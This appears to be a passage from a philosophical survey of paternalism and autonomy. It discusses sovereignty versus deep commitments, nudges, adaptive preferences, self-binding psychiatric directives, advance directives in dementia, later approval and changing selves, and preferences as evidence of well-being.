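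Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because doctors can treat an unconscious patient as her deep commitments require, but it can't serve sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. The officer at the bridge, the son with the dessert and Conly's official with a ban on cigarettes may be right about a person's deep commitments and still have no answer to her claim that the decision was hers.

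Enoch accepts that if someone refuses sex, the fact that she would have agreed under other conditions can never make it permissible, even if her refusal came from a desire she doesn't endorse. He explains this by the enormous importance of sovereignty in sexual matters. A transfusion also invades the body, but he answers that the doctor acts for the patient's own good, and that the absence of an objection may be enough for a transfusion, whereas sex may require a positive wish.

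Enoch draws a similar conclusion about politics. A government can't tell a dissenter that a policy leaves his liberty intact because his own deeper commitments support it. A dictatorship that suited everyone's deep commitments would have something in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. Enoch also sees serious problems in letting a state diagnose which of its citizens' commitments are deep. So his theory gives much stronger support to intervention by a doctor or a friend who knows the person than to Conly's bans.

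Respecting a person's sovereignty is compatible with correcting some of her mistakes. If a composer has made a slip in a score, an editor who corrects it may be respecting her say over the music, and not only her deeper aims. Grill's vegetarian, who picked up beef by mistake, seems similar. But if the composer insists that the note is right, the editor can no longer claim to be respecting her sovereignty, though he might still claim to be loyal to what she cares about most.

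### A nudge that respects both values

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch thinks that nudges don't fully solve the problem, even though they can help people keep their commitments and still leave the decision to them. His example is a diner who keeps kosher but is sometimes weak in the presence of bacon. The cafeteria owner knows that people tend to take what is at eye level, so he puts the bacon somewhere else. The diner keeps his sovereignty because he can still have the bacon at no extra cost, and he ends up eating as his deep commitments require.

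Enoch explains the full ideal of autonomy by comparing it to archery. A skilled archer may shoot well and still hit the bullseye by a fluke. She has both skill and success, but the full achievement is succeeding because of her skill. Some philosophers define knowledge in the same way, as a true belief that a person reaches because she thought well. For Enoch, the full ideal of autonomy is likewise non-alienation because of sovereignty. If the diner resists the bacon by himself, his lunch can be explained by his choice and the fact that he keeps kosher, whereas a good explanation has to mention the owner if the nudge worked.

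An obvious objection is that every choice has causes outside the chooser. Sunstein often points out that the food has to go somewhere. The diner may have resisted partly because a colleague said a kind word that morning, or because of the temperature in the room. Enoch agrees, but says his "because" refers to explanation, not just causation, and what explains an event depends on the context. A struck match explains a fire where everyone takes oxygen for granted, but in a chamber that is supposed to contain no oxygen, the leak explains it. Similarly, the owner's deliberate nudge stands out as an explanation of the diner's choice, while the room temperature usually doesn't.

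Suppose, however, that the owner put the bacon there for no particular reason. The placement has exactly the same effect on the diner, but Enoch says that it will often not stand out, and that the diner then loses little or no autonomy. But the diner contributes just as much to his own lunch in both cafeterias, so it is hard to accept that his choice is less his own in one of them. Perhaps the owner's intention matters to how the owner treats the diner, and not to how far the choice is the diner's own. Enoch comes closer to this view when he suggests that autonomy is partly a matter of relations between people.

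Till Grüne-Yanoff raised another difficulty. If someone tells the diner that a dish contains bacon, this also explains why he leaves it, yet nobody thinks that telling him violates his autonomy. Enoch replies that information feeds into a person's reasoning, whereas a nudge arguably bypasses it. The reply is sensible, but he admits that it adds a different kind of condition. One may then wonder whether the real problem with the nudge was that it bypassed the diner's reasoning.

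Whatever the explanation, the loss comes in degrees. If nearly everyone stays with a default pension, the default explains almost all of a worker's saving, but if the effect is weak, her own decision explains more of it. The loss is also smaller when a sign at the door tells customers that the cafeteria nudges them. Enoch finds a slight shortfall even in someone who leaves his chocolate in the department office to keep it out of reach. However, the 2015 article *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* denies that such policies necessarily undermine autonomy and sets out four conditions under which they don't.

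The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because Enoch doesn't think that every nudge is wrong. A nudge is wrong if the nudger owes the other person a fuller kind of respect, at least when no other consideration outweighs this. Someone who brings up holiday plans only after a good dinner, because his partner is then more likely to agree, may owe her that respect. Enoch doesn't settle when a state owes its citizens the same respect.

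The loss is also smallest for the people a nudge helps most. A diner who would have eaten the bacon had no success of his own for the owner to spoil. He has the final say with or without the nudge, but he keeps his commitment only with it. Only someone who would have resisted anyway misses the full achievement, and the statistical evidence behind nudges isn't enough to identify him. His loss is real but modest because, as Enoch observes, he can no longer know that he resisted without help.

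### Whether the person could accept the standard

Anyone who appeals to a person's deep commitments to overrule her choice needs some way of checking that those commitments are hers. Ben-Moshe suggests two questions. The first is whether the standard that makes her present choice a mistake consists of her own evaluative judgements, as they would be under suitable conditions. The second is whether she could come to recognise that standard's authority by deliberating, rather than through a blow to the head or some nonrational conversion. Paternalism is easiest to defend when the answer to both questions is yes.

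A person's own judgements under suitable conditions may be those of her true self or her ideal self. A true self, in Ben-Moshe's sense, consists of the fairly stable judgements at the centre of a person's outlook, and the evidence for it mostly lies in the past. For example, Mr. R., who is paralysed and wants the hospital to disconnect his ventilator, told his wife two years before his accident that he would never prefer death to life. An ideal self is the present self with more imagination or more coherent judgements, and the evidence for it mostly lies in the future. Suppose Mr. R. wants to die as soon as possible but also says he wants above all to see his son get married next year. He can't have both, so it is reasonable to suspect that he would wait if his judgements were more coherent.

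Ben-Moshe realises that Mr. R. may resent unwanted treatment just as much when doctors invoke his true self as when they invoke their own values. He therefore asks whether Mr. R. could reason his way from what he now thinks to the standard the doctors apply. If Mr. R. could, the doctors still treat him as the authority on what he values. If he never could, their standard is nearly as foreign to him as society's would be.

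This gives doctors a reason to delay but not to refuse for good. On Ben-Moshe's account, they might leave the ventilator connected while Mr. R. takes in what has happened, but they shouldn't do anything that stops him from thinking it through. They, or someone close to him, should know him well and keep talking with him. They should also keep explaining why they believe he could change his mind to people who can hold them to account. If he has worked through the shock over a long period and still wants to die, they should concede that this may be what he really values. Continuing to insist otherwise would be a mistake, or "mere bluff".

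The word "could" is still dangerous, because a doctor can nearly always say that the patient needs a little longer, and every extra day is another day of treatment he has refused. Ben-Moshe sets no time limit, saying the right moment to concede depends on the patient and the situation. By Enoch's argument, the fact that Mr. R. could come to agree is only another kind of hypothetical consent. It may show that the doctors are loyal to his commitments, but it can't give them the right to make the final decision.

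Ben-Moshe also argues that such interference counts as soft paternalism on a slightly wider definition, because a choice that departs from someone's true or ideal self is not fully her own. That definition is too wide. Mr. R. understands his condition and has full decision-making capacity. If a choice counted as involuntary merely because it was out of character, a soft paternalist could override anyone who had changed her mind about something important.

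### Where a commitment comes from

Even a commitment that a person could endorse on reflection may have a troubling history. Enoch describes a young woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers it this way, is glad that she does, and has no higher-order desire that conflicts with this preference. Her preference is deep by the test of harmony, but Enoch finds that it makes her less autonomous.

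Philosophers discuss her case under the heading of adaptive preferences, a term that Jon Elster introduced in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. Elster used the term only for preference changes that happen unconsciously. He contrasted them with "character planning", in which a person deliberately reshapes her own desires. He thought character planning was more compatible with autonomy. Enoch sees some truth in the contrast but considers it too simple.

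Enoch also has a stricter idea of which preferences are adaptive. A fox's preference is adaptive only if he comes to prefer going without the grapes even if he could have them. A fox who still believes the grapes are sweet but leaves to find other food has merely settled for second best. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives the example of a lesbian in Britain in 2012 who came to prefer staying single to marrying because the law didn't yet let her marry the woman she loved.

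An adaptive preference can still be autonomous. Enoch imagines a teenager who wants above all to be a great composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to a successful career in music. Her change of mind is a little irrational, because it makes her happier but isn't based on anything she has learned about music or philosophy. Enoch compares it to believing that the number of stars is even because someone pays you to believe it. But he sees no reason to deny that the new preference is her own.

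The content of a preference also cannot settle whether it is autonomous. Another woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her. And someone could use unjust means to give a person better preferences, but that would not make those preferences autonomous. Enoch therefore looks at how the preference arose. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against the person who holds it shaped it in the appropriate way. The graver the injustice and the larger its part in shaping the preference, the less autonomous it is.

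The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes accidental causes. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, and the man comes to love playing it, that love is still his own. Enoch also allows that a person can later make a tainted preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

Pettigrew offers two counterexamples. In the first, a gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes his self-sufficiency. He joins an activist group only because he can't end the oppression alone, but over the years he comes to value collective work for its own sake. In the second, a society lets boys do as they please because it credits them with innate moral wisdom, but it corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The women end up with better values than the men. Oppression shaped the preferences in both cases, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call them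 any less autonomous.

Enoch could reply that the activist may have made his preference his own. He could also say that the girls may be like the man with the piano, if ordinary moral education shaped their values, rather than the unfairness of giving it only to girls. But these replies depend heavily on what counts as "the appropriate way", and Enoch admits that he relies on intuition to decide that.

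Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. On that account, whether a preference is adaptive in the bad way depends partly on whether injustice produced it. But whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its members get what they want, not counting preferences that are adaptive in the bad way. Pettigrew imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and in which both come to want, in moderation, what they can have. He thinks there may be no fact about whether this society is oppressive.

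The problem is most serious for anyone who judges a society mainly by how well it satisfies preferences. Enoch says that the injustice must be something other than the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain, and he can point to other wrongs. If people in Pettigrew's society beat a woman for applying for a man's job, one can call that unjust without first working out what she wants.

When injustice has produced a preference, respect for the person's deep commitments gives others a weaker reason to leave her alone, or none. Enoch calls this consequence dangerous. It doesn't by itself give others a reason to interfere, and overriding her may still violate her sovereignty. Outsiders can also easily misread a case. Mill thought the state should not forcibly end Mormon polygamy, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch criticises him for not asking what had shaped their wills. But a woman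 may become a man's third wife simply because her community offers her nothing better. In that case her preference isn't adaptive, and taking the option away would only harm her further.

The condition about history can discredit a preference, but it can't supply a replacement. If the woman who goes hungry has no desire at any level to eat more, nobody can justify feeding her by appealing to what she really wants. Anyone who thinks she should eat anyway must appeal to her health or to what her family owes her.

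## Wishes stated in advance, approval given afterwards, and preferences that change

Enoch's unconscious patient never agreed to her transfusion, so the doctors had to rely on what she would have said. Sometimes a person does ask for interference in advance or approve of it afterwards, but objects when it happens. Her actual agreement has an advantage over hypothetical consent, because nobody has to work out what an ideal version of her would say. But she has also actually refused, so anyone who overrules her has to explain why her agreement at one time should outweigh her refusal at another.

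### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists and lawyers named the Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, after him. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a document in which someone with a mental illness consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she specifies. It suits illnesses that come and go, such as bipolar disorder, because a person in a manic episode may refuse treatment that she wants before and after it.

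One early supporter was Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist famous for opposing coercion. He proposed a "psychiatric will" in 1982, mainly to help people avoid forced treatment, according to King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*. He accepted that people who dreaded psychosis could use such a document to request forced treatment.

Dutch law has provided for self-binding since 2008. Under the current rules, anyone aged sixteen or over can write a directive with the professional who treats her. An independent doctor must first confirm that she has mental capacity, the ability to make treatment decisions in line with her own values. She must describe the circumstances that should trigger treatment, the treatment she wants, its maximum length and the conditions under which it must stop.

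When the proposal came before the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in 2001–2002, its drafters argued that it would fill a gap. A patient may stop agreeing to treatment long before she is ill enough for doctors to compel her, and much can go wrong in the meantime. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in an interview study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, spoke to a patient whom doctors could not have admitted without a directive, because the illness never became dangerous enough.

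The German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient cannot revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. She can rewrite it when she is well. Not every legal system would let her bind herself in this way. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors in Switzerland need not follow an advance directive if they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. This safeguard is sensible for most directives, but it could let doctors set aside a self-binding one because the patient's wishes have changed in a crisis, as she expected when she wrote it.

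Ordinary consent, by contrast, can be withdrawn. A patient who signs a form for surgery can change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. Treating a manic patient differently is easy to explain if she has lost capacity. Even without the directive, Feinberg would say that her refusal is not voluntary enough to bind anyone, and with it the doctors don't have to guess what she would want instead.

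If she still has capacity, the directive needs a much stronger justification, because following it would mean overruling a choice she is competent to make. Like a promise, the directive is meant to bind her even if she would now rather not keep it, but the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Ulysses made his promise to himself, so he ought to be able to release himself if he is competent. His crew can ignore him only because the song has taken away his power to decide.

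### What patients say about binding themselves

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the replies of 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% liked the idea of a plan that others should respect even if the person who wrote it disagreed with it during an episode, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me".

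These figures probably overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, much like the wording Sugden criticised in Sunstein's survey about self-control. The respondents' reasons and the dissenters matter more than the percentages. Among the 65 people who rejected self-binding and explained why, 26 said that their thinking when ill was still valid. One described being happy and productive when manic and feared that a psychiatrist would press for a plan that covered mania as well as depression. A majority can't authorise anyone to bind this person, because each directive gets its authority from the individual who signs it.

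In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first report of someone's experience of using one. Jessica, as they call her, is a single mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder. In 2021 she completed a plan that called for hospital admission if she became psychotically manic, and she said staff should follow it even if she later contradicted it. She explained, "That's me being my best friend".

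When she became manic, she did contradict the plan, saying that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should prevail. Her claim about being depressed was plausible because her mood had fallen during the drafting, but the team had paused the work until she recovered. The plan also contained a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and her own account of how mania affects her. Doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she endorsed the plan and her treatment, and she kept the self-binding clause.

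People can be glad that others stopped them and still object to the method. She was frightened when the assessment brought a crowd of people into her home, so she added a request that police come only if necessary.

Jessica's case shows that self-binding can work as its supporters hope, but she is one patient, and the researchers chose her partly because her story illustrated self-binding so clearly. Her case also shows how easily a directive can fail. At least thirteen professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two referred to her plan.

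Even where the law supports self-binding, few people use it. The Dutch health ministry's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024) counts 15,655 court authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. About three a month, or roughly one in 400, relied on a self-binding directive. One obstacle is that a court authorisation can take more than four weeks, as Scholten and colleagues point out, which is too long for someone who wants help at the first signs of mania.

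The trial evidence comes from ordinary psychiatric advance directives, in which people state what care they would prefer in a crisis. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 French patients who had been in hospital against their will in the previous year. They randomly assigned the patients either to usual care or to an offer of help from a former patient in writing a directive. Over the next year, doctors compulsorily admitted 27.0% of those who got the offer and 39.9% of the others.

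The share of patients admitted to hospital at all barely differed, at 35.7% and 39.9%, so the offer seems to have made admissions more voluntary without preventing many of them. It is hard to attribute this to the documents alone, since only 29 people in the first group used one in a crisis, and the peer workers may have helped in other ways. Self-binding directives could have a similar effect. In the Dutch interviews, the policy expert told van Melle and colleagues that for some patients, simply having a directive had been enough to keep them in treatment voluntarily.

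### When the earlier self will not return

Jessica recovered and could say what she thought of her treatment, but people with dementia usually can't. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease described by a medical student. Margo paints the same picture again and again, turns the pages of mystery novels without following them, and is one of the happiest people the student has met. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, while competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

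Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy requires the doctors to withhold the antibiotics. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as her enjoyment of painting, from critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes a life good as a whole. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, which Margo can no longer do. Her earlier decision therefore still stands, by what he calls precedent autonomy. He allows that others might have good reasons, such as compassion, to treat her anyway, but says that doing so would violate her autonomy.

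Dworkin reaches a different verdict about a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood and asks doctors to hold him to it even if he weakens. He thinks the doctors may give the man a transfusion if the man is competent when he pleads for one. Enoch says the same of his weak-willed Christian Scientist. Dworkin's view therefore favours the wishes a person had when she was last able to govern her life, rather than earlier wishes as such.

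The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents may know little about what dementia would be like for them, and that they lose the chance to change their decision just when they find out. She also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about the shape of their whole lives, since many live day to day. Above all, Margo is now a conscious person with something to lose, and she would lose it for the sake of values that no longer mean anything to her.

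Dresser also asks whether Margo is still the same person. On some philosophical theories, a person survives only as long as enough of her memories and other psychological connections do, so severe dementia might leave someone new in Margo's place. The earlier Margo would then have had no more right to refuse antibiotics for that person than for a stranger. But the same reasoning would seem to imply that Margo's savings have passed to a new owner and that her husband is a widower, which nobody believes.

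Her point about ignorance is stronger, but it applies to Margo and not to Jessica. Jessica had been manic and recovered several times before she wrote her plan, so she knew both states from experience. Margo had never experienced dementia when she signed a document giving up her life in that state. A woman who had nursed her own mother through dementia would know more, though only as an observer.

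John Davis proposed another way to settle such conflicts in *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* (2004). When two of a person's preferences conflict, she may have a third preference about which should take priority. Davis argues that respecting her means following this third preference, no matter when she holds it. In his view, people can respect a wish long after a person held it, or before she comes to hold it, just as they can celebrate an event long after it happened.

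On this proposal, Margo's exact wording matters. If she only refused antibiotics in the event of dementia, she may have pictured years of misery and never considered that she might be happy. If she added "even if I seem to be enjoying myself", she anticipated the conflict and said how to resolve it. Margo can't now form a rival view, because she isn't aware of the conflict.

But other people do form rival views. When she was manic, Jessica had a third preference, which was that her present wishes should prevail over the plan. Appealing to a fourth preference would only postpone the problem, since that preference would need authority too. Watson raised the same problem for Frankfurt's higher-order desires when he asked what gave them authority. Ben-Moshe reads Davis as giving authority to the competent self, which would endorse being deferred to. This settles Jessica's case correctly, but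 the justification then rests mostly on competence.

The proposal also gives little support to the intern who wanted to keep Mr. R. on his ventilator. Mr. R. had said earlier that he would never prefer death to life, but this was a prediction, not an instruction to ignore him if he ever did. Even if he had given such an instruction, he is still competent and could withdraw it.

### Approval that comes later

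Davis applies the same idea to preferences that a person has yet to form. Gerald Dworkin had suggested something similar in a 1972 essay, also called *Paternalism*. He said that parents who restrict a child are betting that she will later see the wisdom of it, and he called the approval they expect "future-oriented consent". Rosemary Carter developed the idea in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), which treats the right to be left alone as one that a person can waive by consenting, even after the interference.

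Psychiatry has its own version, the "thank you" theory, which dates from 1975. As Stephenson and colleagues describe it, the theory justifies coercion if a patient needed treatment, lost capacity and regained it, and then approves of what the doctors did. They say such approval is not uncommon, though it varies with the country and the patient's circumstances. Jessica's case goes beyond the theory because she asked for the coercion in advance as well as approving of it later.

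A waiver normally has to be given before the act. If a guest takes a bottle of wine without asking and his host doesn't mind, the host has forgiven him, but the guest still acted without permission. If later approval is what justifies treatment, the justification also depends partly on luck. Suppose doctors treat two equally ill patients with equally good prospects, both against their will. One recovers and thanks them, while the other dies of an unrelated infection before recovering. If only actual approval justifies the treatment, the doctors wronged the second patient but not the first, although they knew the same things about both.

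More plausibly, the doctors may act on the approval they can reasonably expect. But then they are relying on a prediction, so later consent becomes another form of hypothetical consent, which can't give them the final say.

Later approval can also be biased. A retired woman will usually be glad that someone once made her save more, because she now has the money and her younger self went without it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, concludes that such approval can't be enough to justify the interference, since it would always permit others to push people into sacrifices for their later selves. If it were enough, making someone miserable in her youth could be justified by her gratitude for a comfortable old age.

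A more serious objection is that the intervention may itself produce the approval. Sunstein gives the mild example of Jonathan, who liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it. Sunstein admits that relying on such approval may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother.

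Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will strongly want it to be even. Zinke considers the objection that most people have a higher-order desire that nobody tamper with their desires, and answers that the machine could change that desire first. Asking the person afterwards whether her desires were in harmony would therefore be no use, because the machine would have harmonised them.

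The obvious remedy, disregarding any approval that the intervention caused, would exclude too much. Jessica approved of her treatment partly because it had worked. If medication restores someone's judgement and she then judges that she needed it, her approval should still count. Similarly, the warnings Jonathan received may simply have made him appreciate a danger that already existed.

A person's later approval counts in favour of overruling her only if she could have ended up disapproving. A child whose parents make her practise the piano and forbid her to swear may grow up grateful for the lessons and scornful of the ban on swearing. Because her upbringing left her able to reject some of it, her gratitude for the rest is some evidence in its favour. The machine leaves nobody able to complain, whereas Jessica did complain about the assessment in her home. She had also wanted the treatment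 before she received it, so the treatment can't have created her approval.

### Experiences that change what a person values

An intervention can change a person's values by leading to a life that changes them, without any drug or machine. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences personally transformative. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and emigrating may be another. Pettigrew describes a problem that Paul and Sunstein found these experiences raise for the test that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Suppose a woman prefers to stay childless, and the government nudges her into adopting. She bonds with the child and is now glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test if she is asked afterwards, but only because it led to the change in her values.

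Expecting to be glad afterwards is a poor guide even to one's own choices. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she didn't wait, she would love that particular child and be glad she hadn't waited, but this is plainly no reason to conceive now.

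A natural repair is to require approval both before and after. This deals with the woman who wants no children, but Pettigrew thinks it fails in another case. Someone now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If she adopts, she will value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it meets this requirement. But she would do better to stay childless, with a slight regret, than to live a life she hardly values.

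Pettigrew's solution starts from the idea that a person decides on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. Each self has what he calls local utilities, which measure how much she values a whole possible life at that time. To decide, the present self gives each possible life a global utility, which is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves who exist in that life. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both beforehand and afterwards.

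She must normally give each self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent to her. For example, a committed vegetarian may ignore the self who valued eating meat. She may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. Within these limits she may favour her present self, and she may give less weight to a future self in whom she doesn't recognise herself.

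Suppose Ines is a newly qualified doctor in a city. Her government enrols new doctors in rural practice unless they tick a box to opt out. Ines would rather stay in the city, and she felt this even more strongly as a student. But if she went, she would come to love village life.

| Self | Weight Ines gives it now | Value of a life in the country | Value of a life in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 4 | 12 |
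| Present | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Future | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| Weighted average | | 13 | 10.2 |

The country wins by 13 to 10.2, although Ines's present self prefers the city. Once she has moved, she will probably give more weight to the self she has become. If the weights are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the country wins by 22.6 to 10.2. The default is legitimate because the country wins both before and after the move. But if, before moving, she gives her future self a weight of only 0.1 and her present self 0.8, the country scores 8.2 and the city still scores 10.2. The government should then leave her alone, however happy she would have been in the country.

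The table leaves out the low opinion the country doctor would have of the city. That opinion belongs to a self who exists only if Ines goes, so it doesn't affect the value of staying. Pettigrew thus avoids the mistake of judging the choice by whether she will be glad she made it. In the case of the unhappy parent, if the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99 and childlessness scores 120, so the case for the nudge fails.

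However, the method does not fully avoid the problem of manufactured approval. In the case where Ines gives her future self a weight of only 0.1, suppose the village doctors' welcome is so intense that she would come to value country life at 300 instead of 30. The country now scores 35.2, and the default, which was illegitimate, becomes legitimate only because it would change her more. As long as the future self has some weight, a big enough change in her values will always make the default legitimate. Pettigrew allows people to disregard selves with abhorrent values, but a self with an artificial passion for village life is hardly abhorrent. He needs a further rule about how a future self may acquire its values.

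The same difficulty arises in his example of the woman who wants no children. He supposes that she values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if she adopted. With a quarter of the weight on her future self, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12, so he concludes that the government may nudge her to adopt. Yet he had introduced this nudge as one that seems illegitimate. Perhaps we should accept it after all because she would gain so much, but it is hard to be confident that the 128 after the change and the 12 before it are on the same scale.

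Officials would also have to find out the weights, which people seldom discuss. Pettigrew suggests that they could look at what a person says and has chosen, and at how similar people choose. Someone who says she can't recognise herself in the parent she would become probably gives that parent little weight. Similar information matters even for a nudge that raises a worker's pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month, because the nudge's legitimacy depends on how much weight she gives to her retired self.

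Many people have never settled on any weights. Pettigrew would still allow a nudge if there is strong evidence that the person would settle on weights that favour it. If she would choose weights that oppose it, he thinks the government may not shape her ends before she has settled on them, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He bases this objection on the government's power over citizens. He doubts that such a nudge must violate autonomy, because the new parent may sincerely endorse her new values when she reflects on how she got them.

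### Stability, competence and independence

A wish from another time is a better reason to override a present refusal if it is stable. But a directive left unchanged for twenty years may show only that its author forgot about it, and many of the doubters in the survey by Gergel and colleagues worried about plans that went out of date or did not fit what later happened. Jessica's wish was more convincingly stable, since she returned to it after an experience that gave her every opportunity to reject it. Margo's contentment may also last for years, so her doctors can't decide whether to follow her directive on stability alone.

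If Ronald Dworkin is right, Margo's earlier wishes take priority over her present ones because she was competent when she signed the directive and is not competent now. A patient must understand what she is asking for when she writes a directive, and a doctor must establish that she has lost this understanding before he enforces it against her. Gergel and colleagues mention a model on which doctors could enforce a directive whether or not the patient still had capacity, but most of their survey respondents seemed to assume that she would have lost it.

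Independence from the intervention matters most for approval given afterwards. A request made in advance easily meets this condition, unless someone pressured the person making it. Patients and professionals in all three countries that Scholten and colleagues studied raised this concern, and they suggested involving a trusted relative or a neutral third party in the drafting.

The hardest case arises when earlier and later wishes meet all three conditions but the present refusal is also competent. Suppose Mr. R.'s doctors could be almost certain that in two years, through his own reflection, he would come to be glad to be alive. His competent self before the accident and his competent self two years from now would then both disagree with his present refusal. On Pettigrew's method, their combined weight might well favour keeping him alive. But Pettigrew offers his test for nudges, which leave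 the decision with the person. It could support introducing Mr. R. to someone who has lived for years on a ventilator, or asking him to wait until he has met her. If he hears her out and still asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator, they would need some other argument to refuse.

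## The view that a person's good, not her preferences, does the justifying

Mr. R.'s doctors could argue that life on a ventilator would still be good for him, and that this gives them a reason to keep him alive whatever he prefers now or would come to prefer. Most people will find this argument alarming in his case, but in milder cases a person's well-being may be a sounder justification for intervention than her true preferences.

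Economists have long avoided this kind of argument. As the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), they identified well-being with the satisfaction of preferences, so they could let individuals decide what made their own lives better or worse. If people also choose what they prefer, interfering with their choices can only harm them. Hausman thinks the findings of behavioural economics have undermined this way of deferring to people.

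### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, proposed that a person's preferences are often good evidence of what is good for her, though they don't make it good. Similarly, a gardener's choice of plants doesn't make them thrive, but her neighbours can learn from it what grows well in the local soil, provided that she knows what the nursery sold her, understands the soil and is trying to grow things that thrive.

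As Hersch explains in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, a person's choices are evidence of her good only if she has true beliefs about her options, can judge what is good for her, and is aiming at her own good. Someone who doesn't know that her drink contains arsenic fails the first condition. Someone in despair may fail the second. A woman fails the third if she knowingly drinks from a poisoned water supply because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people are in danger. She is well informed and thinking clearly, but she isn't trying to benefit herself, so her choice doesn't show what would benefit her.

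Ruth, the smoker, underestimates her risk of cancer, so her smoking is poor evidence that smoking is good for her. Her friends can look at what cigarettes do to people, without having to work out what a fully informed Ruth would choose. But if she knew the risk, judged well and was thinking of her own good, they should usually trust her, since she knows far more about her life than they do.

Some theorists still defend the stronger link. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. Sarch (2015) doubts that even the weaker link is secure, because Hausman and McPherson have not shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available.

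Hersch raises the related worry that we must already know something about well-being to tell whether someone is a good judge of her own. Hausman relies on platitudes for this, such as that illness makes people worse off. Hersch replies that the same platitudes also support other kinds of evidence, which can conflict with people's preferences. He cites a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman in which patients' later evaluations of a colonoscopy hardly depended on how long it lasted. The evaluations correlated much better, at 0.67, with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. A patient may therefore prefer a longer examination that ends gently to a shorter one with less total pain. Platitudes about pain can't settle which examination is better for her, but platitudes are enough to establish that lung cancer is bad for Ruth, and many public health measures need little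 more than that.

### Mistakes without a true self

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) describes his friend Mary, who is close to being diabetic. At a dinner party on Tuesday, she eats two helpings of chocolate mousse. She knows what she is eating, unlike Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who doesn't know that her wine is poisoned. On Wednesday Mary feels ill, wishes she had more self-control, and rejects her preference of the day before for the mousse.

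Hausman thinks nobody has to decide whether Wednesday's preference is Mary's true one or whether she is really a lover of food who has not yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing. In his view, her choice was a mistake if it could be expected to harm her, judged by general rules about what is good for people. To justify displaying fruit more prominently than mousse, he needs three premises: fruit is healthier, being healthier is good, and mousse has no other generally important advantage.

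The last premise is the weak one, because people eat mousse for pleasure. Hausman must mean that the extra pleasure usually matters less than health. That is plausible for Mary but much less so for a healthy guest who eats mousse twice a year.

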